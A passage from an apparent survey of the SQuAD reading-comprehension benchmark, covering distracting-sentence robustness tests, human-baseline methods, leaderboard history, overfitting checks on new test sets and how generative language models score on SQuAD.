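To check whether the remaining words were as meaningless as they looked, the group gave crowdworkers 200 questions that the model had answered correctly. Workers who saw the full questions had an F1 of 80.6, while those who saw the shortened versions had 31.7. When workers chose between a shortened question and an equal number of words picked at random from the original, they preferred the shortened question only 53.7% of the time.

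Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, because training rewards the model for high confidence on real questions but never for low confidence on nonsense. They got similar results with copies of the model saved early in training, so overtraining is not the cause. To reduce the problem, they continued training with the shortened questions added and rewarded the model for spreading its probability over many spans on those questions. Accuracy on normal questions did not fall. The average shortened question grew to five words, and people's F1 on such questions rose to 51.6. The question about Astor's money was now shortened to "spend Astor money on ?".

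The program searches for deletions that preserve the answer, and a one-word question is so unlike the training data that DrQA's response to it reveals little about the model's normal behaviour. The result therefore does not show that DrQA ignores everything except "did" in the full question. The first word removed can be more informative. One question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage names different places for the Broncos and the Panthers. The program removed "Broncos" first, and the model still gave the right answer with about the same confidence, although nothing in the question now indicated which team was meant.

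### The distracting-sentence test

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the passage without changing the question. The sentence resembles the question but does not answer it, so the right answer stays the same. A system that understands the passage should be unaffected, while one that looks for the closest match to the question should take its answer from the new sentence.

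Their main method, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps. The example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites and changes names and numbers to similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list with one entry for each of 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
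3. About 50 grammatical rules combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

This leaves up to five sentences per question. AddSent tests the system with each one added to the end of the passage and keeps the one that lowers its score most. A milder method, AddOneSent, picks one of the approved sentences at random, without testing the system first.

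One passage reports that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." When asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, an ensemble of BiDAF models changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 development questions. Every one of them lost more than half of its F1 or close to it under AddSent. The table shows some of the results:

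| System | Original passage | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression from 2016 | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Match-LSTM (Wang and Jiang's model) | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| RaSoR | 76.2 | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| ReasoNet, several models combined | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| Average of all sixteen | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

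Most of the crowdworkers' 13.1-point drop under AddSent has little to do with the added sentences. AddSent keeps the worst result from as many as five attempts, and people make occasional mistakes on any question. When workers got a question wrong that they had previously got right, their answer came from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely. AddOneSent avoids repeated attempts, so it is the fairer comparison. Under AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost 28.8 on average.

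People notice that NBC is not ABC, so they are rarely misled. Jia and Liang also checked 100 sentences that had fooled BiDAF and found only one that could count as an answer, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

This experiment establishes that the systems used word matching, because it changed only the added sentence and kept the system, the question and the right answer the same. The pattern of failures also fits this explanation. Among the questions that the combined BiDAF models still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those on which they failed. The models also failed less often on short questions, since changing one word of a short question leaves the added sentence with few words in common with it.

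But the systems did not rely only on word matching. They kept about three fifths of their normal F1 when a random distracting sentence was added to the passage. Some of that score comes from questions for which the method produced no usable sentence and left the passage unchanged, so better reading accounts for a smaller share.

In some failures, BiDAF returned a very long span because the predicted end moved to the added sentence but the predicted start did not. The single BiDAF model gave answers longer than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures.

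A third method, AddAny, searches for the ten words, many of them from the question, that most lower a particular system's score. The result is gibberish rather than sentences. The average F1 of four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7, but much of this drop was specific to the system under attack. The words that reduced BiDAF's F1 to 4.8 left Match-LSTM's at 58.4. AddAny is therefore better evidence of how far someone can lower one network's score than of a shortcut in SQuAD.

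### What training on distracting sentences repaired

In SQuAD, the sentence that resembles the question nearly always contains the answer, so training on it does little to discourage a model from relying on close matches. The obvious remedy is to add counterexamples to the training data. Jia and Liang generated a distracting sentence for each training question, without the crowdworkers' corrections, and retrained BiDAF. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on normal passages fell by less than a point.

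They then moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the passage and used a different list of false answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, barely above the original model's 34.3. It seems to have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, ignoring the last sentence and avoiding certain names.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both giveaways. They inserted the distracting sentence at a random place and drew the false answer from all the training answers of the same type. Their system was a version of BiDAF with ELMo, one of the strongest on the leaderboard in January 2018. The table shows its F1 after different kinds of training:

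| Training data | Normal passages | Sentence at end | Sentence at beginning | Sentence at random place | At beginning, new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent sentences | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

In the first row, a better system with pretrained word vectors still lost half its score. In the third row, the gap to normal passages shrinks to six to eight points, wherever the sentence is. Position was the more important of the two giveaways, since a model trained with varied positions but a fixed list of false answers lost only 3.7 points when the list changed.

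Wang and Bansal also added an input marking which passage words have a synonym or an opposite in the question. Without distracting sentences in training, this raised the score under AddSent by only two points, because the information is rarely useful in ordinary SQuAD. Combined with training on the varied sentences, it brought the score to 78.9 and recovered almost all of the loss on normal passages. In nearly two thirds of the remaining errors, the model had also been wrong on the unchanged passage. In a third, it chose the added sentence. Most of these sentences had a changed name, or were badly formed and did answer the question.

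All the test sentences come from the same rules and differ only in position and false answer, so the gain from the repair might not extend to distracting sentences written by a person.

### What version 2.0 closed and what it opened

Version 2.0 changes the question instead of the passage. A system that always returns the closest match gets every unanswerable question wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues also point out that training on similar examples largely protects a model against Jia and Liang's sentences, whereas the crowdworkers' questions remained difficult for 2018 systems trained on tens of thousands of them.

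Version 2.0 also introduced a new shortcut, in which a system earns a point by recognising the style of an unanswerable question without reading the passage. The style is somewhat informative, since Asai and Choi's question-only classifier beat guessing by 13 points. Likely clues include jumbled names and words such as "never".

This shortcut can't produce a high score alone, because the system must still find the right spans for the answerable questions. But it can determine whether a model answers or abstains when the evidence from the passage is inconclusive. It is unclear how often this happens, since the classifier shows only that the clue exists. Measuring it would require a different test, such as adding "never" to answerable questions in ways that don't change their answers and counting how often a full system then abstains.

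Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, tested whether a model trained on version 2.0 uses the whole question. They replaced a name or another word in a question with a different one of the same type, and looked for cases where the model gave the same answer with a higher probability. One passage describes how the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT-large answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, the model gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99.

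The search succeeded on 34% of the questions that the model answered when it made one replacement, choosing from at most 32 randomly drawn names. Larger searches succeeded on more than half. Replacing other words succeeded more often, on over 60% of questions with the small search and up to 95% with the largest.

Not all of these altered questions are fair. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful cases of each kind. Of those with changed names, 84% were sensible questions with a different answer or none, compared with only 51% of those with other words changed. The rest of the second group included nonsense such as "Who built the monks?" and questions whose answer had not changed. The result for names is therefore more reliable. If the 84% also holds for the small search, BERT wrongly kept its answer to at least one sensible altered question in about 29% of cases.

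This shows that changing an essential part of a question can make BERT more certain of its answer. It doesn't mean that BERT overlooks a changed name 29% of the time, since one success among 32 candidates is enough to count. The evidence is stronger than that from one-word questions, because a person could ask most of the altered questions.

The same small search succeeded on 70% of questions with a model trained on version 1.1, about twice the rate for version 2.0. The comparison is not quite even because the version 1.1 model had no way to abstain, but it suggests that training on unanswerable questions makes a model more sensitive to details. Adding altered questions to the training data reduced the problem further, even for kinds of replacement absent from that data, and did not lower the normal score. It also improved the results on Jia and Liang's sentences, which suggests that missing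 a change in the question and being misled by a similar sentence are partly the same weakness.

### Distraction tests since 2025

The scores from 2017 are now mainly of historical interest because none of the sixteen systems was a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) still cites the 2017 study to support the claim that transformer models with near-human SQuAD scores remain vulnerable to distracting sentences. The experiments with BERT by Welbl and colleagues are better support for that claim, although BERT is itself an old model.

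Recent work has mostly moved to other datasets. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) uses an automatic search to add coherent but distracting material to questions for large language models. Accuracy fell substantially across several models and datasets, even though the texts stayed short. Changing the models' instructions helped little, but further training to address the problem helped much more, as it had with BiDAF.

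*Sieve and Sage* (2026) gives a language model questions along with a passage that contains the answer, then adds other passages that might mislead it. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.6% with passages designed to distract and to 22.8% with passages that contradict the right answer. These percentages would fit a set of 57 questions, in which case the drops would be six and seven questions. The contradicting passages also pose a different problem from Jia and Liang's sentences, because a reader who finds that two sources openly disagree may choose the wrong one without having misunderstood either.

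## How systems passed the human baseline and what the leaderboard could show

In early 2018, systems began to score higher than people on SQuAD's public leaderboard, though adding one sentence to a passage could mislead them. News reports said that machines could now read better than humans. Whether the scores supported this claim depends largely on how the Stanford group had measured human performance.

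### How the human scores were made

Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the 2016 human baseline from the reference answers they had already collected. They treated the second answer to each question as the human prediction and scored it against the others. On version 1.0, this gave an EM of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8 on the test set, and an EM of 80.3 and an F1 of 90.5 on the development set.

A gap of 3.7 F1 points between two sets of roughly 10,000 questions each is too large to be ordinary sampling error. It probably arose because each worker answered the questions for a whole article, and the test set has only 46 articles. One careless worker with an F1 of 50 instead of 90 would lower the test score by almost a point.

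The version 1.1 leaderboard shows higher human scores, 82.304 EM and 91.221 F1, which the 2018 paper repeats without explaining the change. Data cleaning can explain little of the increase. Only 83 questions were removed between the two versions, and even if all of them were test questions that the human had got wrong, EM would have risen by less than a point. Extra reference answers probably don't explain it either, because they would have raised systems' scores too, and Rajpurkar and colleagues report that Wang and Jiang's model did about equally well on both versions. The best guess is that the human scores were calculated differently, such as by using a different worker's answer, but neither paper documents such a change.

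This method understates human performance. On a question with three reference answers, a system's answer is compared with all three and gets the best score, while a person's answer is compared with only the other two. Each worker's mistakes also count in full, because the workers' answers aren't combined. The workers also had little reason to be careful, since they earned only six cents per question at the suggested pace of 24 seconds and a rate of $9 an hour.

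People also didn't know how much of a phrase SQuAD's answers usually include, while a system could learn this from 87,599 training examples. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "1996" and "in 1996". Both are correct, but scoring one against the other gives an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67 (the paper mistakenly gives 0.5).

Trischler and colleagues made their own estimate of human performance on SQuAD. They had four English speakers answer 1,000 development questions and compared the answers with the second set of crowdworker responses. EM was 65.0, and F1 was 80.7, almost ten points below the 2016 F1 for the development set. The four were probably no worse at reading than the crowdworkers. If "the second set" means one reference per question, having fewer references could alone explain most of the difference, since Bulian and colleagues found that extra references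 raised the F1 of three systems by about 7.5 points.

*FQuAD* (2020), which introduces a French counterpart to SQuAD, scores each of three human answers against the other two and averages the results. Clark and colleagues do much the same for TyDi QA. This makes the baseline less dependent on one worker, but each score still reflects a single person's answer. Pooling many people's answers can matter far more. Clark and colleagues report that combining 25 annotations per question raised the human estimate for Natural Questions by around 15 F1 points. The gain would be smaller for SQuAD, whose questions leave less room for disagreement.

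For version 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired new workers to answer every development and test question, at a suggested pace of one minute each. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote. For example, if three of five workers mark "gravity", one marks "under gravity" and one marks the question as unanswerable, the human prediction is "gravity". They broke ties by choosing an answer over an abstention and a shorter answer over a longer one. The resulting human scores on the leaderboard are 86.831 EM and 89.452 F1. The version 2.0 baseline therefore combines answers from about five people per question, while the version 1.1 baseline uses one person's answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that the older method probably underestimates human accuracy.

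The strongest human baseline for version 1.1 comes from Miller and colleagues, who answered the questions themselves. Each participant first practised on 500 training questions and compared the results with the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 development questions in the interface the crowdworkers had used, and reached an average F1 of 95.1. The participants were graduate students and postdocs, not typical readers, but systems trained on SQuAD learn from far more than 500 questions.

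The choice of baseline moves the date on which machines overtook people by more than three years:

| Human estimate | F1 | First version 1.1 leaderboard entry above it |
|---|---|---|
| Trischler and colleagues, four people | 80.7 | January 2017 |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2016 test set | 86.8 | November 2017 |
| Official version 1.1 baseline | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| Miller and colleagues, after practice | 95.1 | April 2020 |

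The comparison is rough, because the first and last estimates come from development questions and the leaderboard uses the hidden test set.

### The scores on version 1.1

The leaderboard of Stanford University dates each entry. These are the main steps on version 1.1:

| Date | System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2016 | Match-LSTM, boundary model | 60.474 | 70.695 |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+ (ensemble), Microsoft Research Asia | 82.650 | 88.493 |
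| 26 September 2018 | nlnet (ensemble), Microsoft Research Asia | 85.954 | 91.677 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT (ensemble), Google | 87.433 | 93.160 |
| 21 May 2019 | XLNet, Google and Carnegie Mellon | 89.898 | 95.080 |
| 24 July 2021 | ANNA, LG AI Research | 90.622 | 95.719 |
| | Human baseline | 82.304 | 91.221 |

The January 2018 headlines about systems passing the human baseline were based on EM alone. Microsoft's r-net+ beat the human EM by 0.346 points, or 33 of the 9,533 test questions. Alibaba's SLQA+, dated two days later, beat it by 13 questions. Both systems were still more than 2.5 points below the human F1.

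Systems passed people in EM almost nine months before they passed them in F1, probably because the two scores treat answer boundaries differently. The crowdworker's EM was 8.9 points below the F1, while r-net+'s was only 5.8 points below. People more often marked roughly the right words. The system was better at reproducing the exact span another worker would have marked, which is a real skill on this test but has little to do with reading better.

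Rajpurkar and colleagues, who created SQuAD, wrote in their 2018 paper that systems had passed human EM but were "still far from true language understanding", citing work on shortcuts and distracting sentences. They offered version 2.0 as a harder test.

Microsoft's nlnet missed the human F1 by 0.019 points on 9 September 2018 and passed it on 26 September. Nine days later, a single BERT model reached an F1 of 91.835, so systems no longer needed to combine several models to beat the human baseline on both exact match and F1.

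### The scores on version 2.0

Version 2.0 held out for less than ten months.

| Date | System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 | DocumentQA with ELMo | 63.372 | 66.251 |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT (single model), Google | 80.005 | 83.061 |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA (ensemble), HIT and iFLYTEK | 87.147 | 89.474 |
| 18 September 2019 | ALBERT (ensemble), Google and TTIC | 89.731 | 92.215 |
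| 4 June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble), Ricoh | 90.939 | 93.214 |
| | Human baseline | 86.831 | 89.452 |

Early in 2019, Stanford University's *default final project handout* for a language-processing course still described the leading systems as approaching human performance. On 20 March, an ensemble from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK passed the human scores in both EM and F1. It beat the human EM score by 28 questions, but the F1 score by only 0.022 points, equivalent to about two of the 8,862 questions. Facebook's RoBERTa, a single model, passed the human F1 score in July 2019 but fell one question short in EM. Six days later, an anonymous single model called UPM beat both human scores.

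Passing the human baseline on version 2.0 means more than passing it on version 1.1, because the systems had to beat a vote among several people. By June 2021 their lead had grown to 4.1 points in EM and 3.8 in F1, too large to be due to chance. But faults in the data don't affect people and systems equally. A careful reader who finds an answer to a question wrongly labelled as unanswerable is marked wrong. A system trained on questions written in the same way can learn to abstain when it meets similar wording.

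The leaderboard appears to be dormant. Stanford's page still has instructions for submitting a system, but the latest entries, from 29 September 2023, scored below the human baseline. No entry has beaten the top scores from 2021. When Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, checked the leaderboard's code in March 2025, the last change was from 13 October 2023.

### What a small lead means

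The top three systems on version 2.0 have EM scores of 90.939, 90.871 and 90.860. These scores correspond to 8,059, 8,053 and 8,052 correct answers out of 8,862 questions.

A question that two systems both get right, or both get wrong, does nothing to separate them. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. If the first system alone is right on b questions and the second alone on c, the first leads by b − c. For the lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it has to satisfy roughly:

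|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

The top two systems' six-question gap would be significant only if they disagreed on fewer than ten questions in the whole test set. Each made just over 800 errors, so they almost certainly disagreed on many more, and their order could be due to chance. By the same test, r-net+'s 33-question lead over the crowdworker in January 2018 would be significant only if the two disagreed on fewer than about 280 questions, but each had missed more than 1,600. The result reported in the headlines was therefore statistically a tie, even on EM.

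The formula also treats every question as independent. The version 2.0 test set covers only 28 articles, and a system that handles one subject badly may answer many questions about it wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Faults in the reference answers make the ranking even less reliable. If wrong labels are as common in the test set as they seem to be in the development set, they affect 3.5% to 5.5% of the questions. IE-Net gets 9.1% wrong, so wrong labels could account for up to about 60% of its errors. On version 1.1, when the strongest systems gave answers that matched no reference exactly, human raters accepted most of them. A team can therefore gain a few tenths of a point by matching more closely where the crowdworkers started and ended their answers, or by reproducing their mistakes.

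Some leads also reflect effort rather than a better method:

- **Ensembles.** The top 14 entries on version 2.0 all combine several models. The best single model has an EM of 90.059, nearly a point behind IE-Net. Combining models raised BERT's EM on version 1.1 from 85.083 to 87.433, about the same as two years of later progress on single models at the top of the version 2.0 board.
- **Extra training data.** Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, before training it on SQuAD. They estimated the benefit at 0.1 to 0.4 points of F1, which is more than the distance between many neighbouring entries.
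- **The development set.** A team can train on these public questions as well as check its system with them. Miller and colleagues identified three version 1.1 entries that did. One of them, XLNET-123++, scored 94.903 on the hidden test set, compared with 94.930 for the same team's earlier XLNET-123, so the additional questions brought no visible gain in F1. They only made its development score worthless.

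### Whether teams had overfitted the hidden test set

*Adaptive overfitting* can happen even when the test questions are secret. Teams get a score for each submission and keep the changes that raise it, and other teams copy the leaders' methods. After several years, the best systems might owe part of their scores to features that happen to suit these 9,533 questions but not others.

Miller and colleagues tested this by writing new questions. They split the difference between a system's losses on the original test set S and a new set S′ into three parts:

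L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L is the system's average loss, and D and D′ are the populations of questions from which the two sets are sampled. The first bracket measures adaptive overfitting. The second measures how much harder or easier the new kind of question is. The third is sampling error in the new set, which is small when the set has thousands of questions. If the new questions come from the same population as the old ones, the second bracket is close to zero, and a large drop in score is evidence of overfitting.

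The group therefore copied the original collection process as closely as it could. It drew 48 unused articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, took their text from around June 2016, and used Stanford's code, instructions and interface. The two differences were that the group recruited workers directly through Mechanical Turk, because the Daemo platform no longer existed, and that workers handled at most five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article.

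It then built three more test sets the same way from *New York Times* articles of 2015, Reddit posts of January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Passage lengths matched those in SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues had required teams to upload working programs to CodaLab, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 leaderboard systems for version 1.1 on the new questions, exactly as submitted.

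| | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7,938 | 10,065 | 9,803 | 9,885 |
| Average F1 drop, systems | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| F1 drop, BERT-large | 1.9 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| F1 drop, people | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Points gained per point on the original test | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.36 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, the systems lost 1.5 points on average, and 95% of them lost no more than 2.7. The ranking changed little, and XLNet stayed first. Scores on the new test set rose with scores on the old one in close to a straight line over the whole range. If teams had been fitting the old test set, gains on the new one would probably have tapered off among the later, higher-scoring systems. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. Scores on the much more heavily used development set also matched the test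 scores, except for the three systems trained on it.

The strongest systems lost more on the new test set than the weak ones. XLNet dropped by 2.7 points and an old BiDAF model by only 0.7. Human readers also dropped by 2.7 points, from 95.1 to 92.4. The new questions or their reference answers are probably a little less clean, which lowers the scores of the most accurate readers most. Overfitting would also produce larger drops for the strongest systems, but it can't explain the human drop, because the human readers had never adapted to the old test set.

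### What happened on other kinds of text

The systems did much worse on Reddit and Amazon than on Wikipedia. XLNet, which had matched practised human readers on Wikipedia, fell from 95.1 there to 81.7 on Amazon product reviews, about ten points below the human score of 92.1. The older BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 56.2. People also lost about three points, so some of the drop comes from the questions, but the systems' average loss exceeded people's by 11 points on Reddit and 14 on Amazon.

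This is stronger evidence against the "better than humans" claims than the results with distracting sentences, because nobody designed these passages to mislead a system. Crowdworkers asked ordinary questions about ordinary text, and only the source of the text changed.

Miller and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the drop. Outside knowledge was needed for 20.3% of the Reddit questions and 18.8% of the Amazon questions, compared with 8.3% of those in SQuAD. But when the group predicted each system's score from its results on each type of reasoning, the different mix of reasoning types explained almost none of the drop. Answer types and grammatical differences between question and passage explained only a small part.

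XLNet also lost nearly 10 points in F1 and 40 in EM on the *New York Times* questions, a problem that its leaderboard score did not reveal. The much larger drop in EM suggests that the model usually found the right part of the passage but marked the wrong boundaries. Cleaning up unusual punctuation did not fix this, and the closely related XLNET-123 was not affected.

Progress on SQuAD carried over to the other texts. A gain of one point on the original test came with a gain of about 1.2 points on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon, so the better systems lost less when the text changed. Miller and colleagues also tested several entries from a 2019 competition, all trained on six question-answering datasets. The best of these, Delphi, beat every system trained only on SQuAD on both Reddit and Amazon. Many of the others showed little or no benefit from the extra data, and all of them remained well below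 the human readers.

### A saturated test and an overfitted one

A test is *overfitted* when systems have adapted to its particular questions and score higher on them than they would on new ones of the same kind. It is *saturated* when scores are close to the highest that its questions and labels allow. Scores on a saturated test can be accurate, but they no longer show which of the good systems are better.

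By 2020, systems had saturated version 1.1 without noticeably overfitting to it. XLNet's score held up on new Wikipedia questions as well as the human score did, and the two scores were within a tenth of a point of each other on both the old and new test sets. For version 2.0, there is good evidence only of saturation. Nobody has rebuilt its test set in the same way, and the existing one is smaller than version 1.1's, with many ensembles separated by only a few questions.

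New questions of the same kind can fix an overfitted test, but on a saturated test they produce another tie, as the new Wikipedia set did. Questions about Amazon reviews reopened a gap because they tested something that SQuAD had never measured.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, describe SQuAD as one of several saturated language benchmarks. Systems outscored people on six of the eight benchmarks in their comparison, and the human baseline ranked 30th on SQuAD 2.0. They attribute these results to low pay and a lack of training for the human participants, faulty reference answers, and the practice in version 1.1 of scoring one arbitrary worker's answers against those of two others. They also object that other benchmarks tested people on only a fraction of the questions, but SQuAD's human scores cover the whole test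 set.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that the published scores neither establish nor rule out superhuman performance. For SQuAD, the results of Miller and colleagues allow a more definite answer up to 2020. The best systems of that time were about as good as practised people at marking answers in Wikipedia paragraphs, but clearly worse than them on Reddit posts and product reviews.

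## What SQuAD measures in generative language models

A generative language model writes its answer to a SQuAD question token by token and is not limited to the words of the passage. It may paraphrase, add an explanation, or answer from facts it learned in training. Unless a researcher constructs a null score for it, it can abstain only by writing text that the scoring program counts as an abstention. Its SQuAD score therefore depends on the prompt and the expected format as well as on how well it reads the passage.

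### A correct reply with an EM of zero

The reference answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Suppose a model replies, "Precipitation falls because of gravity." The reply has five tokens, one of which is in the reference, so precision is 1/5 and recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or about 0.33, and EM is 0. The reply "gravity" would have scored 1 on both.

When a reply of n tokens contains a one-word reference answer, F1 is 2/(n + 1). A correct reply of 19 tokens scores 0.1.

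*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) measures how much this matters on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. On the same conversations, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 18.7 with one answering prompt and 52.9 with another that asked for terse answers. Even two scores called "token F1" may not be comparable, because scoring rules differ. The paper gives "The country is Sweden" an F1 of 0.40 against "Sweden", whereas SQuAD's official script drops "the" and gives 0.50.

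A reply that abstains in words, such as "The passage does not name the treaty", also scores 0, so researchers convert such replies into empty strings before scoring or detect them another way.

### Fine-tuning, examples and instructions

T5, a Google model from 2019, treats every task as turning one text into another. For SQuAD, its input is the question and the passage, and its target is the answer text. Fine-tuning on thousands of these pairs trains it to write short answers in the passage's own words, so the official scores work almost as well for T5 as for BERT. For version 2.0, developers can use a fixed word such as "unanswerable" as the target when the passage doesn't contain an answer.

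Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, the passage and the question, while a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, which show the model how long an answer should be. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 reached an F1 of 59.5 on SQuAD 2.0 without examples and 69.8 with them. The second figure is slightly higher than that of the best system in the 2018 paper, but fine-tuned systems were already above 90.

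Telling the model that it may abstain can matter more than examples. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested this on the full SQuAD 2.0 development set. One prompt simply asked for an answer, and the other also told the model what to reply if the passage did not contain one. These are the zero-shot results:

| Model | EM, plain prompt | F1, plain prompt | EM, with the hint | F1, with the hint |
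|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) | 55.4 | 58.6 | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 59.5 | 62.3 | 87.8 | 90.5 |
| OPT-IML (30 billion) | 57.8 | 60.6 | 81.2 | 83.5 |

The hint raised F1 by 23 to 31 points, mostly because the models stopped answering unanswerable questions. But F1 on answerable questions fell by an average of 8.3 points across SQuAD and two other datasets. Adding two examples to the hint made almost no difference for the Flan models and lowered OPT-IML's EM to 74.5.

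A plain prompt therefore mainly tests whether the model will abstain without being told that it may. The Flan models were trained on a large collection of tasks that includes SQuAD's training questions, so their high scores with the hint are "zero-shot" only in the sense that the prompt contained no examples.

Some published figures are hard to interpret. Sekharan and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Bahak and colleagues in which ChatGPT had an EM of 44.4 and an F1 of 67 on version 1.1, but an EM of 18.1 and an F1 of 56 on version 2.0. EM and F1 are always equal on unanswerable questions, so the 38-point gap on version 2.0 would have to come entirely from the answerable half, where F1 would exceed EM by about 76 points, compared with 23 on version 1.1. The F1 for version 2.0 was probably calculated differently.

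### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a November 2026 experiment, Sekharan and colleagues used 10,000 of the 11,873 public development questions. They chose the prompt by automatic search and required the models to return either a short answer or an empty list. They also fine-tuned three open models on 87,000 of SQuAD's training questions.

| Model | EM | Unanswerable questions it answered | Answerable questions without an exact match |
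|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 85.2 | 8.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 86.7 | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 56.9 | 51.1% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 66.3 | 39.8% | 27.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 87.5 | 6.0% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 71.4 | 28.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 94.2 | 5.4% | 6.1% |

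Fine-tuning teaches a model how SQuAD's crowdworkers marked answers and when to abstain. A small fine-tuned Llama can therefore have a higher EM than Claude or Gemini, but this does not mean that it reads better. Of the 1,053 answerable questions that Claude missed, it abstained on 165 and gave answers that differed from the reference answers in wording or content on the other 888.

Sekharan and colleagues conclude that their best fine-tuned model beats the previous record, the leaderboard's 90.9. But the leaderboard uses the hidden test set, and their result comes from public questions. Their F1 also differs from the official one because it marks each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for a partial match, and leaves out correct abstentions.

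The 94.2 is surprisingly high. Llama 3.3 70B exactly matched a reference on 93.9% of the answerable questions, although it could abstain and crowdworkers often disagreed about where an answer begins and ends. The best EM on the version 1.1 leaderboard is 90.6. The questions kept for version 2.0 may be easier, or the model may have encountered the development answers before fine-tuning. Sekharan and colleagues kept the development questions out of their own training data, but this doesn't rule out earlier exposure.

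Their results also raise doubts about the remaining "errors" on unanswerable questions. They gave a separate language model the passage, the question and the answer, but not SQuAD's label, and asked whether the passage supported the answer. It accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers to supposedly unanswerable questions and 517 of Gemini's 564. These accepted answers make up 7.7% and 10.3% of all the unanswerable questions in the sample, close to the 7% to 11% that people had found to be mislabelled. Many of them may therefore be right. But the judging model could wrongly accept the same plausible answers that Claude and Gemini did, and nobody has checked the several hundred cases by hand.

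Developers of new models also use SQuAD as one of many routine tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models, compares 12 base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, using prompts with five examples each. F1 ranged from 86.0 to 93.5, with Olmo 3 7B at the top and Qwen3 8B at 89.2. In a multiple-choice version, however, Qwen3 got 97.5% right and Olmo 3 got 96.9%. The four-point gap in F1 probably reflects how the models word their answers more than how well they find them. Such a test can show that a model reads badly, but it can't rank good models.

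### What the models may have seen in training

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) distinguishes between exposure to a test's source text, its annotations and its annotation guidelines. SQuAD is vulnerable to all three. Its passages come from Wikipedia, which most language models train on. Its training and development files have been public since 2016, and its papers describe the crowdworkers' task.

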